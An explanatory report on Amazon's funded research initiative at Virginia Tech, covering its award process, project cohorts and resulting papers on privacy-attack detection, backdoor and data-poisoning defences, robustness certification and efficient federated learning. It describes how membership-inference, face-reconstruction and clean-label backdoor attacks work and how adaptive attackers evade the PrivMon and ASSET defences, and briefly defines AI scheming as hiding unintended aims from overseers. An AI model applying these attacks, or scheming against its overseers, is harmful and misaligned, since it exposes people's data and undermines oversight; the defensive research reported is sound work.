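# The Amazon–Virginia Tech Initiative's faculty research awards and what the funded projects produced

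## How the awards are made and who has received them

Amazon funds the Amazon–Virginia Tech Initiative for Efficient and Robust Machine Learning, a research programme in Virginia Tech's College of Engineering. Virginia Tech announced the partnership in March 2022, after Amazon had chosen Arlington, Virginia, for its second headquarters. The state's $1 billion investment in higher education had helped to attract the company. Naren Ramakrishnan, an engineering professor who heads the university's Sanghani Center for Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics, directs the initiative. It supports doctoral fellowships and four or five faculty-led research projects a year. It funded 18 projects in its first four academic years, and Virginia Tech announced five more on 29 October 2026.

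Ramakrishnan says "robust" in the initiative's name means that algorithms and models resist errors and adversaries. "Efficient" has its ordinary meaning of getting the same result with less computing, data or energy.

### Some machine-learning terms

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. One project description from 2024 mentions open language models with 180 billion of them. Training sets these values. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. A developer pays most of the cost of training before a model goes into use but pays for inference with every query, so a company with many users has reason to cut both costs.

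A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it produces text by making these predictions one after another. A foundation model is a single trained model, for text or images or both, that serves as the base for many uses. Adapting it to one of those uses often takes fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's existing parameters to a task or a manner of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things out without correct answers to copy, a reward signal scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

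Federated learning trains a shared model on data that should stay on many separate devices, such as phones or home speakers. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters, which the server averages to update the shared model. The server never sees the data, which protects privacy but also leaves the model open to backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone plants training examples that teach the model to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular word, and to act normally otherwise. Other attacks don't require any part in the training. An attacker with black-box access, who can query a model and read its answers but can't see its internals, can sometimes reconstruct pieces of the training data.

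### From call to award

In the first round, applicants emailed a single PDF to the Sanghani Center's operations manager. Faculty members could join several proposals but serve as principal investigator (PI), the person who leads and is responsible for a project, on only one (Virginia Tech, 2022). The initiative also kept the right to negotiate awards to serve the programme's overall goals. Two years later, it added a step in which Amazon scientists commented on abstracts and faculty could rework their ideas before writing full proposals, according to Virginia Tech's announcement of the 2024-25 awards.

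By 2026 the procedure had a fixed timetable, which Virginia Tech's *Frequently Asked Questions* for that year sets out:

1. The call opened on 24 February.
2. Applicants had until 17 March to upload an abstract of at most one page to a portal that Amazon runs.
3. Amazon reviewed the abstracts and was to reply by 6 April, inviting some of the applicants to write a full proposal.
4. From 13 to 24 April Amazon held optional sessions in which applicants could discuss their plans with its researchers.
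5. Full proposals, three to four pages plus references, were due on 27 April.
6. A joint committee of Virginia Tech faculty and Amazon researchers judged them, with decisions due by 30 June.
7. Projects were to begin in August or September, most of them for one year.

For the 2025 round, Virginia Tech's *Frequently Asked Questions* limited the full proposal to three pages, not counting references and CVs. Those pages covered the problem, the planned activities, the team, a rough budget and any intellectual property the team was bringing to the project.

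In both years the typical award was $50,000 to $100,000 in direct costs, the money for the research itself before university overhead. It can pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, faculty time, travel or equipment. If a project runs as sponsored research, the committee arranges for the overhead to be covered as well, so researchers do not have to cut their budgets to pay for it. A cohort of five would therefore cost between $250,000 and $500,000 a year in direct costs. This is an estimate because Virginia Tech's announcements of the first four cohorts do not list amounts for individual projects.

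Virginia Tech reported that the committee chose four of 14 proposals in 2022 and five of 17 the following year, just under 30 percent each time. The announcements for 2024-25 and 2025-26 omit the number of applicants, so it is unclear whether the awards have become more competitive.

The committee's stated criteria are technical merit, potential to advance machine learning and opportunity for impact. The initiative's website lists Ming Jin and Chang-Tien Lu among the committee's Virginia Tech members, and both have received awards. The list is headed "2022 - 2023" and their awards came later, so it does not establish that either of them sat on the committee when it considered their own proposals. The University of Illinois, which has a similar arrangement with Amazon, stated in its 2024 call that board members who had submitted proposals could not take part in the judging. Virginia Tech's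 questions and answers for 2025 and 2026 contain no such rule, though members may step aside in practice.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Amazon gained a good deal of control over who may compete, because abstracts became compulsory and only the applicants it invited could submit full proposals. In 2025 an abstract had been an optional way to get advice, and Virginia Tech told faculty that "abstracts can not be rejected".

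In both 2025 and 2026, Amazon judged abstracts by its interest in working with the researcher, the project's fit with Amazon's objectives, and the uses the project could support. In 2025, applicants whose projects fit poorly received discouraging feedback, which they could ignore. In 2026, a poor fit could end an application before the joint committee considered it. The committee still picks the winners, but from a list that Amazon has already shortened. The change saves researchers from spending weeks on a full proposal that Amazon does not want, but the committee's Virginia Tech members may never see a technically strong idea that is of no use to Amazon. How often that happened in 2026 is unknown, because neither partner has published the number of abstracts Amazon turned away.

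Eligibility has widened. Virginia Tech's *Call for Research Proposals* (2023) invited proposals only from College of Engineering faculty, while the 2025 and 2026 calls also included faculty from the statistics and mathematics departments. Each PI was still limited to one proposal in 2025, but the 2026 rules allow a faculty member to submit several abstracts or proposals.

The list of topics also changed. Both calls cover better foundation models, cheaper training and inference, reasoning, AI agents and what Amazon calls responsible generative AI, which includes attacks on models and defences against them. The 2026 list adds personalization and several kinds of agent, including ones for coding and cybersecurity. Under responsible AI, it adds measuring "frontier risks (e.g., scheming, deception, AI autonomy)" and aligning models against them. Scheming here means that a model pursues aims its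 developers did not intend while hiding this from the people who oversee it. Autonomy concerns how far a model can act without human direction. AI safety researchers have long worried about these risks, but the 2026 call is the first since at least 2024 to list them explicitly as a funding target. Good enough proposals on other subjects are still welcome in principle.

Amazon very probably writes most of the list of topics. The 2025-26 call from the University of Southern California's centre with Amazon opens with the same topics, in the same order, as Virginia Tech's 2025 call. Both invite applicants to bring "your/your institution's unique viewpoint", which reads like a template for several universities. The 2024 Illinois call describes its feedback sessions as a "matchmaking exercise" between the PI's interests and Amazon's, and Virginia Tech's 2026 timetable uses the same words.

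### The cohorts

The table lists the projects by cohort, meaning the group funded for one academic year. It draws on Virginia Tech's announcements, including the one for 2025-26, and shortens four long titles. The department listed is the principal investigator's.

| Cohort | PI | Co-PIs | Department | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | Peng Gao | Ruoxi Jia | Computer Science | Platform-Agnostic Privacy Leakage Monitoring for Machine Learning Models |
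| 2022-23 | Ruoxi Jia | Yalin Sagduyu | Electrical and Computer Engineering | FEDGUARD: Safeguard Federated Learning Systems against Backdoor Attacks |
| 2022-23 | Ismini Lourentzou | – | Computer Science | Toward Unified Multimodal Conversational Embodied Agents |
| 2022-23 | Walid Saad | – | Electrical and Computer Engineering | Green, Efficient, and Scalable Federated Learning … |
| 2023-24 | Lifu Huang | – | Computer Science | Semi-Parametric Open Domain Conversation Generation and Evaluation … |
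| 2023-24 | Ruoxi Jia | – | Electrical and Computer Engineering | Cutting to the Chase: Strategic Data Acquisition and Pruning … |
| 2023-24 | Ming Jin | – | Electrical and Computer Engineering | Safe Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Systems with Stakeholder Alignment |
| 2023-24 | Ismini Lourentzou | – | Computer Science | Diffusion-based Scene-Graph Enabled Embodied AI Agents |
| 2023-24 | Xuan Wang | – | Computer Science | Fact-Checking in Open-Domain Dialogue Generation through Self-Talk |
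| 2024-25 | Muhammad Ali Gulzar | – | Computer Science | Privacy-Preserving Semantic Cache Towards Efficient LLM-based Services |
| 2024-25 | Ruoxi Jia | – | Electrical and Computer Engineering | A Framework for Durable Safety Assurance in Foundation Models |
| 2024-25 | Xuan Wang | – | Computer Science | Reasoning Over Long Context with Large Language Models |
| 2024-25 | Wenjie Xiong | Gretchen Matthews, Pedro Soto | Electrical and Computer Engineering | Efficient Distributed Training with Coding |
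| 2024-25 | Dawei Zhou | Bo Ji | Computer Science | Revolutionizing Recommender Systems with Large Language Models … |
| 2025-26 | Muhammad Ali Gulzar | – | Computer Science | Foundations on the Code Comprehensibility of Large Language Models |
| 2025-26 | Ming Jin | – | Electrical and Computer Engineering | Enhancing Foundation Model Reasoning through Reinforcement Learning with Novel Reward Design |
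| 2025-26 | Chang-Tien Lu | – | Computer Science | Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems |
| 2025-26 | Tu Vu | – | Computer Science | Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer |
| 2026-27 | Five PIs, names not found | – | – | Five projects on the efficiency, security and trustworthiness of agentic workflows |

Twelve people led the first 18 projects, and five of them (Jia, Lourentzou, Jin, Wang and Gulzar) led eleven. Jia worked on four projects in the first three cohorts, three as PI and one as co-PI with Peng Gao. All twelve leaders come from two departments. Mathematics has been represented only by Matthews and Soto, the co-PIs on Xiong's project. Some repetition is to be expected with 14 or 17 proposals in a round, and a researcher with a good first year has results to show in the next application. At the abstract stage, Amazon also considers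 whether it wants to work with a particular researcher, which may favour people its scientists already know.

The projects' subjects have changed with the industry's interests. In 2022, Amazon took part through the division behind Alexa, its voice assistant, and two of the four projects dealt with federated learning, which suits home devices. At a joint event in April 2023, Ramakrishnan said the initiative would expand into deploying LLMs, combining them with reasoning, and developing interfaces that mix text with other media (Virginia Tech, 2023). By the third cohort, four of the five projects concerned LLMs or foundation models, and Amazon's liaison came from a division named Artificial General Intelligence.

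None of the 18 projects has fairness (equal treatment of different groups of people) as its stated main aim. Jin's 2023-24 project comes closest because it aims to serve the needs of everyone with a stake in a chatbot, but the parties listed are users and service providers. Fairness is also absent from the 2025 and 2026 topic lists, where the closest item is "international/cultural alignment", new in 2026.

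### The 2026-27 projects

The fifth cohort has barely started. Its five projects focus on the "efficiency, security, and trustworthiness of agentic workflows", according to Virginia Tech's notice of 29 October 2026. An agentic workflow is a job that one or more LLMs carry out over many steps. At each step, a model selects the next action, which may involve other software, for example to search a database, run code or send a message.

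An agent runs another round of inference at every step, so a fifty-step task can cost many times as much as a single answer. Agents are harder to secure than plain chatbots because they read web pages and messages that an attacker may have written, and they can act on what they read. They are also difficult to trust because an early mistake can carry through to the end, where the user may see only the finished result.

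The 2026 call left room for such work under faster inference, the coordination of multiple agents, and the robustness of multi-agent systems and their adherence to guardrails, which are the limits a developer places on a system's behaviour. Research on scheming or deception could also count as work on trustworthiness, but nothing in the notice indicates that any of the five projects addresses it. The notice does not name the investigators, and the opening lines of the announcement, as carried by the press-release distributor Targeted News Service, name only the year's student fellow, Hani Alomari. The titles of the five projects could not be found.

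None of the initiative's earlier cohorts had a common theme, and Ramakrishnan recommended the first one for its breadth.

### Tying papers to awards

University researchers usually have several sources of funding and publish on similar questions for years, so a paper by a funded professor on the funded subject may have no connection to Amazon's money. A *reported output* is a paper that the project's own report lists as a result, or that acknowledges the award. A *related paper* is one by the funded researcher on the funded subject with no stated link to the award. Saad's report on the 2022-23 project, for example, lists a book chapter and a paper on a method called SpaFL, so both are reported outputs. Even a reported output might have been produced without the award, which may have been one grant among several.

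Public project reports exist only for the first cohort. As of July 2026, the initiative's website described the planned work for the 2023-24 and 2024-25 projects but named no resulting papers, though Xuan Wang's 2024-25 summary briefly mentioned preliminary improvements. The website did not include the 2025-26 cohort. Linking papers to these later projects therefore depends on the papers' acknowledgments. The website also lists twelve publications from the early period but does not assign them to projects. At least one, on estimating mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another), matches the research of a student fellow, Qing Guo, and none of the faculty projects. Being on the list therefore links a paper to the initiative but not necessarily to a faculty award.

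The site contains errors as well. Virginia Tech's list of abstracts for 2024-25 puts the description of Xiong's project on distributed training under Xuan Wang's name, though a correct summary of Wang's work on long documents appears further down the same page. The site also lists one student fellow, Ying Shen, with the research interests and adviser of another, Yi Zeng. The news releases are a safer source for who received money and for what, but the 2023 report on the joint event misspells the names of three of the six speakers who held awards.

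## Projects on attacks, privacy and safe behaviour

Five of the funded projects aim to protect models from attackers, protect the people whose data the models handle, or keep the models' behaviour safe. The two from 2022-23 led to papers with detailed test results, mostly on models that classify small images. The public record of the three later projects consists mainly of plans.

### Spotting privacy attacks in a stream of queries

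Black-box access exposes a model's training data to two main kinds of attack. In a membership inference attack, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model predicts drug doses for one disease, for example, finding that a person's record was in the data suggests that the person has the disease. In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like, such as the face of someone a face-recognition model can identify.

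Both attacks work even when a service returns only a label, such as "cat" or a person's name. To find out whether an image was in the training data, the attacker sends it, then sends slightly altered copies to see how much alteration it takes to change the label. If it takes a lot, the image was probably in the training data, because labels tend to be harder to change for training images than for new ones. To reconstruct a face, the attacker starts with a computer-generated one, sends many variations of it, and uses the labels to work out which changes bring it closer to the target person.

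Hiding a model's confidence scores does little to protect the privacy of its training data. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier attack that used only the model's predicted labels. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, the attack correctly determined whether an image had been in the training data 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 88 percent for attacks that also used confidence scores.

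*PrivMon* reportedly came out of Peng Gao and Ruoxi Jia's 2022-23 project. It appeared at RAID 2023, a security conference, and one of its seven authors, Anoop Kumar, was the project's sponsor at Amazon. The paper has no acknowledgements, so the link to the award comes from Virginia Tech's project report, which mentions a joint paper at that conference.

The original plan was to look for "self-similar, low-utility model queries", as Virginia Tech put it in 2022. The finished system checks only for similarity. An attacker sends many versions of one image, while ordinary customers send pictures that differ a good deal. For each new query, PrivMon works as follows:

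1. An existing image-recognition network, AlexNet, turns the picture into a list of numbers describing its features. Rotating a photograph changes most of its pixels but has much less effect on these features.
2. The system converts the features into a code of 2,048 yes-or-no values. Similar pictures tend to get the same values, so it can search a small group of past queries and skip the rest.
3. It finds the two most similar pictures among the last 5,000 queries and averages their distances from the new one.
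4. If the average is below a fixed threshold, the system refuses to answer or returns a random label.

The defender must see each query before the model answers it, but does not have to retrain or alter the model. Most earlier defences changed how the model was trained or added noise to its answers, which often reduced accuracy.

Ko and colleagues tested the system against four attacks, and the table shows some of their results. A detection score of 1 means the system separates attack queries perfectly from ordinary ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Guessing gives an attack success score of 0.5 on membership and 0 on faces.

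| Attack | Images | Detection score | Attack success without PrivMon | Attack success with PrivMon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, by searching for the smallest change that flips the label | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.500 |
| Membership, by shifting the image | CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.793 | 0.535 |
| Membership, by shifting the image | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.739 |
| Membership, by rotating the image | CIFAR-100 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.573 |
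| Face reconstruction | FaceScrub | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
| Face reconstruction | CelebA | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.120 |

PrivMon did worst against the attack using shifted CIFAR-100 images, where attackers were still right 74 percent of the time. The attack needs only five queries per image, which probably gives PrivMon too few to interrupt. PrivMon wrongly rejected at most 4.5 percent of ordinary queries in these tests, and usually under 2 percent.

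Blacklight, an earlier detector that compares pixels, scored little better than guessing on shifted and rotated copies. But it reduced attackers' success at face reconstruction about as much as PrivMon did. The early queries in a reconstruction are nearly identical, so comparing pixels also catches them. Ko and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around Blacklight by leaving out the near-duplicates.

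They also report that PrivMon detects an attack by its second query, but their detailed results for face reconstruction list 256 and 258 queries, with a 2 in brackets that may count from a later point in the attack. Even 258 is small compared with the roughly 57,000 queries that a full reconstruction takes.

Attackers who know PrivMon's design can do better. In one test, they worked on 2,500 images at once, so that copies of the same image arrived too far apart to be in the system's memory together. PrivMon missed 90 to 98 percent of their queries. Enlarging the memory to 100,000 queries cut that share to between 9 and 30 percent, but the system then rejected up to 10 percent of ordinary queries. In another test, attackers altered each query so that its features looked different, and they judged membership correctly up to 81 percent of the time on CIFAR-100.

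Ko and colleagues respond that such evasion takes too long. If the system remembers the last *w* queries and handles *Q* queries a day, an attacker who needs *M* queries and wants no two of them in memory together must spread the attack over about *w* × *M* ÷ *Q* days. With a memory of 5,000 queries and traffic of a million queries a day, an attack of 50,000 queries would take 250 days. At ten million queries a day, it would take 25 days unless the operator enlarged the memory.

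The argument is much weaker for shifted and rotated copies. Ko and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 1,196 days to get past the 100,000-query memory, but that is the time for 27,500 queries, or 11 rotated copies of each of 2,500 images. At that rate, the 11 queries for a single image would take about half a day.

The system also handles only images. Ko and colleagues left text to future research, so their results do not show whether the method would work for chatbots, which many later projects studied.

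### Backdoor attacks and the FEDGUARD project

A backdoor attacker needs to control only a small part of the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker stamps a pattern, the trigger, on some images and changes their labels to a chosen class. Clean-label attacks are harder to notice because the attacker leaves the labels correct and makes only faint changes to the images. Jia's group devised one such attack, Narcissus, which can work with 25 poisoned images among 50,000.

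Jia and Yalin Sagduyu led FEDGUARD, a project to block different kinds of backdoor attack in federated systems and find a systematic way to measure the risk. As an example of the harm, Virginia Tech's project report describes a chatbot that makes sexist or offensive remarks when a user's message contains a trigger word.

The project report lists three published papers and one manuscript as results, but describes no test of any of them in a federated system. Sagduyu, whose research includes wireless networks, did not co-write the three published papers. The work is about backdoors in general, and how much of it could help a federated system depends on what each method requires.

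### Finding the poisoned data

Most earlier detectors of poisoned images train a model on the suspect data and then look for images that it handles oddly. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) train a separate detector to respond differently to clean and poisoned images. The defender needs a "base set" of clean images, 1,000 in the main tests, but does not need labels for them.

Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the detector to give roughly the same score for every class on the base set. The other adjusts it to give uneven scores across classes on the suspect data. Clean images are in both sets, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images are only in the suspect data, so their scores become uneven, which makes them detectable.

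This simple version has two weaknesses. If poisoned images are rare, each training batch contains hardly any, so the adjustments mostly affect clean ones. If the attack takes many rounds of training to work, the detector has time to memorise everything. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner step, in which a small network picks out the most suspicious images in each batch and the detector makes only those outputs uneven. At the end, the defender sets aside the half of the data with the most suspicious scores, fits a bell curve to the remaining scores, and removes every image whose score falls far outside it. This works only if the attacker has poisoned no more than half the data.

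Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven earlier detectors across 56 attack settings. In tests of seven attacks on a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 95.8 percent of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the clean ones. The best earlier method, confusion training, caught 83.5 percent. After the defender removed the flagged images and trained a new model, the triggers worked 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent without a defence.

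Much of ASSET's lead comes from one attack, Narcissus. ASSET caught 92 percent of the Narcissus images, while one rival caught 12 percent and the others caught none. On three of the other six attacks, confusion training caught slightly more than ASSET did.

ASSET's advantage was larger in two newer ways of training. When a model first learned from unlabelled images, ASSET detected 95 percent of the poisoned ones, compared with 26 percent for the best competing method. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on poisoned data, the figures were 97 and 70 percent.

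An attacker with full knowledge of ASSET can evade much of its protection. In Pan and colleagues' tests, such an attacker cut the detection rate for Narcissus to 36 percent, and a simple stamped trigger still worked 58 percent of the time after the defence. Using the flagged images to make the model unlearn the backdoor brought every attack's success rate below 4 percent. In one case, however, ASSET had wrongly flagged 37 percent of the clean images, and unlearning reduced the model's accuracy to 71 percent. An attacker who did not know which network the defender used had little success.

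ASSET needs the whole training set in one place, which a federated server does not have. A device could run ASSET on its own data, but an attacker who controlled the device could skip it. The paper's acknowledgements name the Amazon–Virginia Tech initiative and Cisco, which supports the project report's link between the paper and the programme.

### Finding data that is clean

ASSET and many other defences depend on their base set being clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences with a few poisoned images in their base sets. One detector caught 99.95 percent of poisoned images with a clean base set of 100, but only 3 percent when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors left triggers working 13 percent of the time with a clean base set, but 82 percent of the time when eight of the base set's 1,000 images were poisoned.

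Someone who has collected all their training data from the internet may have no trusted source for a base set. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested whether existing tools could pick out 1,000 clean images from a poisoned CIFAR-10. They tried five tools on four attacks. The tools did worse than random selection in about half of the combinations, and each tool did so at least once. When the attacker had switched labels, for example, 83 percent of the randomly selected images in the affected class were clean, compared with 69 and 72 percent for two of the tools.

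Zeng and colleagues also hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Each person inspected 1,000 images, 100 of which the researchers had poisoned. People missed about 8 percent of the poisoned images when an attack changed only the labels, and 11 percent when it changed both labels and images. When an attack changed only the images, they missed over 86 percent, close to the 90 percent expected from random guessing. The CIFAR-10 images were just 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones, but the researchers left that question open.

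Their own method, META-SIFT, is based on the observation that poisoned data differs systematically from clean data, so a model trained on the clean part should make large errors on the poisoned part. META-SIFT looks for the split that makes these errors as large as possible. Trying every split would be impossible, so it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to belong in the clean part.

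Every image starts with a weight of 1. The method trains a model briefly, tries out an update, and adjusts the weights so that the model does worse on the images with low weights. It repeats this process from different random starting points, averages the weights over slightly altered copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest weights in each class. Zeng and colleagues tested the method in twelve attack settings on four datasets and report that its selections were 100 percent clean under a wide range of attacks. Defences using these selections worked about as well as, or better than, those using a base set drawn at random from clean data.

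META-SIFT also takes one pooled dataset as input, so a federated server could not use it directly. It appeared in October 2022, early in the award year, which suggests much of the work came before the award. Yi Zeng did part of the work as an intern at Sony AI. Jia's 2023-24 project was on a related question, how to choose the most useful training data.

The unpublished manuscript describes another way to get a base set. The defender reconstructs images from the suspect model using model inversion, the technique that PrivMon is designed to stop. According to Virginia Tech's report, images that only look like clean ones are not enough for a successful defence. The researchers therefore changed the inversion method to produce images on which the model's predictions are also stable.

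### Proving how much damage a trigger can do

In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) sought a mathematical guarantee of robustness, because tests against known attacks cannot rule out a new one that works better. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image to make a model misclassify it. Backdoor triggers are one kind, and others exploit weaknesses that a model already has, without any poisoned training data.

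Earlier certification methods calculated the worst possible pattern for each image separately. An attacker using a universal perturbation must apply the same pattern to every image, so the guarantees from those methods were too pessimistic. The new method has two stages.

For every test image and every wrong class, it first calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the model's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. The bound has the form

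margin ≥ *a* · *δ* + *b*,

where *δ* is the pattern, and *a* and *b* are values that depend on the network and the image. If the right-hand side is above zero for every wrong class, the pattern cannot fool the model on that image. An optimisation program then searches all allowed patterns for the one that leaves the fewest images with this guarantee. The share that remains is a floor for the model's accuracy on the batch, whatever pattern the attacker picks. A further theorem extends the floor from the batch to new images of the same kind, minus an allowance for error that shrinks as the batch grows.

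Zeng and colleagues tested the certification on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using five network designs. They report much tighter floors than image-by-image methods gave, and they could also identify a backdoor's target class. The guarantee covers only patterns that change no pixel by more than a set amount. A bright sticker stamped on an image may exceed that limit. A low floor can be hard to interpret, because a weak model or a loose calculation can produce it.

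This FEDGUARD result suits federated learning best because it requires only the finished model and some labelled test images, so a server could use it without seeing any device's data. The operator could use it to measure the risk but not to remove a backdoor. Other researchers have since addressed the same threat in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024), which cites the paper and is about training networks for which such guarantees can be proved.

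### Later projects on safe behaviour and private data

Ming Jin's 2023-24 project addressed the conflicting interests of people who use or run a chatbot. For instance, a company may want long conversations while a user wants a short, correct answer. Virginia Tech described a plan to combine reinforcement learning with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions by parties who affect one another. The single reward signal in ordinary reinforcement learning can hide such conflicts. Game theory offers ways to represent both sides' preferences and look for behaviour that each can accept.

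*Skin-in-the-Game*, a paper at the 2024 ACL conference on language technology, has a language model assess a decision from the viewpoints of the people the decision affects. The paper fits the project's subject, but a link to the award is unconfirmed. Jin's later award is for work on reasoning, specifically the design of reward signals.

Jia's 2024-25 project addressed the safety of foundation models that are fine-tuned after release, a problem that grows as the models are more widely used. A developer can make a model safe before release, but thousands of others may then fine-tune it for their own purposes, and the developer cannot check every version. Virginia Tech's announcement described protection at three stages. Before release, researchers would modify the model to remove harmful content absorbed from its original training data. During fine-tuning, they would add safety constraints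 so that a customer's adjustments would be less likely to undo the earlier work. Once the model was in use, they would monitor it continuously.

The constraints on fine-tuning look like the hardest part to enforce. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can require them, but someone who has downloaded a model's parameters can leave them out. The plan does not specify which case it covers. BEEAR, a 2024 method for removing backdoors from language models, may be an output of the award because it fits the plan's first stage, but this link is also unconfirmed.

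At the initiative's workshop in October 2025, Jia gave a short talk on "A Compositional Framework for Proactive AI Safety". According to Virginia Tech, this is a separate research project that Amazon sponsors, and it is not among the four faculty awards for 2025-26. An acknowledgement of Amazon that doesn't name the initiative could therefore refer to either source of money.

Chang-Tien Lu's 2025-26 project aims to let a small model on a phone or hospital computer reason together with a large model that a company runs remotely, while protecting sensitive data before the remote model receives anything. The small model can keep data private, but it reasons less well than the large one. If it sends a query to the large model, it may pass on medical, financial or shopping records. Virginia Tech says this could also happen with Alexa and smart-home systems.

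A local model can remove a patient's name from a question without harming the answer, but the remote model may need the patient's age, symptoms and medication to give the right advice, and those details may also identify the person. Muhammad Ali Gulzar's 2024-25 cache avoids this problem for repeated questions by answering them locally. Lu's project addresses new questions that the local model cannot answer well, and its published description does not yet explain how it would decide which facts to send.

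## Projects on cheaper training and inference

Five of the projects try to make training or inference more efficient. Walid Saad's project aims to reduce the traffic between devices that train a model together. Ruoxi Jia's 2023-24 project concerns the choice of training data, and Wenjie Xiong's deals with slow machines in large training runs. Muhammad Ali Gulzar's 2024-25 project addresses the computation spent on questions a model has already answered. Tu Vu's addresses the fine-tuning that developers repeat for every new version of a model. Saad's and Jia's projects led to papers that acknowledge the initiative. The papers closest to Gulzar's and Vu's projects came out before the two researchers received their awards.

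### Sending thresholds instead of weights

Federated learning puts a heavy load on a phone or home speaker, which has to train a model and also send and receive the whole model in every round. *SpaFL* (Kim, Saad and colleagues, 2024) reduces both the training and the communication required by pruning the model, or removing the parts that contribute little.

Image-recognition networks consist largely of filters, groups of parameters (also called weights) that together detect one pattern. SpaFL gives each filter a threshold, *τ*, between 0 and 1. A device averages the sizes of the filter's *n* weights, ignoring plus and minus signs, and removes the whole filter if

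(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) ÷ *n* < *τ*.

Removing whole filters lets the device skip their calculations. Pruning single weights here and there saves much less computing in practice. Each round then works as follows:

1. The server sends the current thresholds to a random sample of devices.
2. Each device checks which thresholds have changed since the last round. A falling threshold means that the filter was important across devices, and the device adjusts its own weights slightly in response.
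3. The device prunes its model, then trains the remaining weights and the thresholds on its own data. A penalty on low thresholds pushes it towards more pruning.
4. The device returns only its thresholds, and the server averages them.

Suppose one layer has 64 filters of 576 weights each. An ordinary system sends 64 × 576 = 36,864 numbers for that layer in each direction. SpaFL sends 64, or 0.17 percent as many. The weights stay on each device, so each one ends up with its own version of the model.

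When Kim and colleagues froze the weights at their starting values and trained only the thresholds, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 10 to 61 percent.

Their main tests simulated 100 devices with uneven shares of three image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FMNIST, which shows items of clothing. The table compares SpaFL with FedAvg, the standard method, and with whichever rival pruning method was most accurate on each set. In the "local only" rows, devices prune and train without communicating.

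| Images | Method | Accuracy (%) | Data sent (gigabits) | Computation (FedAvg = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | SpaFL | 89.2 | 0.19 | 23 |
| FMNIST | FedAvg | 88.7 | 133.8 | 100 |
| FMNIST | FedSpa | 89.3 | 55.3 | 51 |
| FMNIST | Local only | 84.3 | 0 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | SpaFL | 69.8 | 0.45 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 61.3 | 258.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedP3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local only | 57.1 | 0 | 16 |
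| CIFAR-100 | SpaFL | 40.8 | 4.6 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 35.5 | 10,712 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fjord | 39.1 | 5,251 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Local only | 33.8 | 0 | 18 |

SpaFL greatly reduces communication, but its accuracy gains over other pruning methods are modest. FedSpa was very slightly more accurate on FMNIST, and SpaFL's two-point lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Sharing the thresholds raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 13 points over local training, so the devices learned from one another.

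Operators can't set the amount of pruning directly, so they have to try several penalty settings to get the desired size. Kim and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and their method again beat FedAvg on CIFAR-10. They did not test language models.

The paper acknowledges the Amazon award and a National Science Foundation grant. Saad's team met monthly with Joe Wang of Amazon, and Virginia Tech's project report lists Alexa devices as a possible use. The first author, Minsu Kim, became one of the initiative's student fellows in 2023-24, so Amazon continued to support this line of work after the faculty award ended. The later faculty projects were on other subjects, and none has "federated learning" in its title.

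### Choosing which data to buy or drop

Jia's 2023-24 project aimed to find the most useful data to acquire and to remove examples that add nothing. The obvious way to value an example is to train a model with and without it and compare the results. Doing this for 50,000 examples takes about 50,000 training runs, and the values might change with a different model.

Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, valued examples without training the final model at all. They measured how far the training data is from a validation set, a trusted sample of the data that the model should handle well. Their measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things at the lowest total cost. If each dataset is a collection of piles of earth, one pile per example, the distance between the datasets is the least work it takes to turn one collection into the other:

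distance = minimum of Σ *π*(*i*, *j*) × *C*(*i*, *j*).

Here *π*(*i*, *j*) is the amount moved from training example *i* to validation example *j*, and *C*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of moving one unit between them. The cost combines the difference between the two images with the difference between their labels. Two labels differ more if images with those labels generally look less alike. Moving an image of a ship labelled "cat" therefore has a high cost, whether it is matched with a real cat or a correctly labelled ship.

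The program that finds the optimal plan also produces a number *f* for each training example. Subtracting the average *f* of the other examples from an example's own *f* shows how the distance would change if that example had slightly more weight. If three examples have values of 6, 2 and 1, the results are 4.5, −1.5 and −3. Giving the first example more weight would increase the distance between the training data and the validation set, so it should be removed first.

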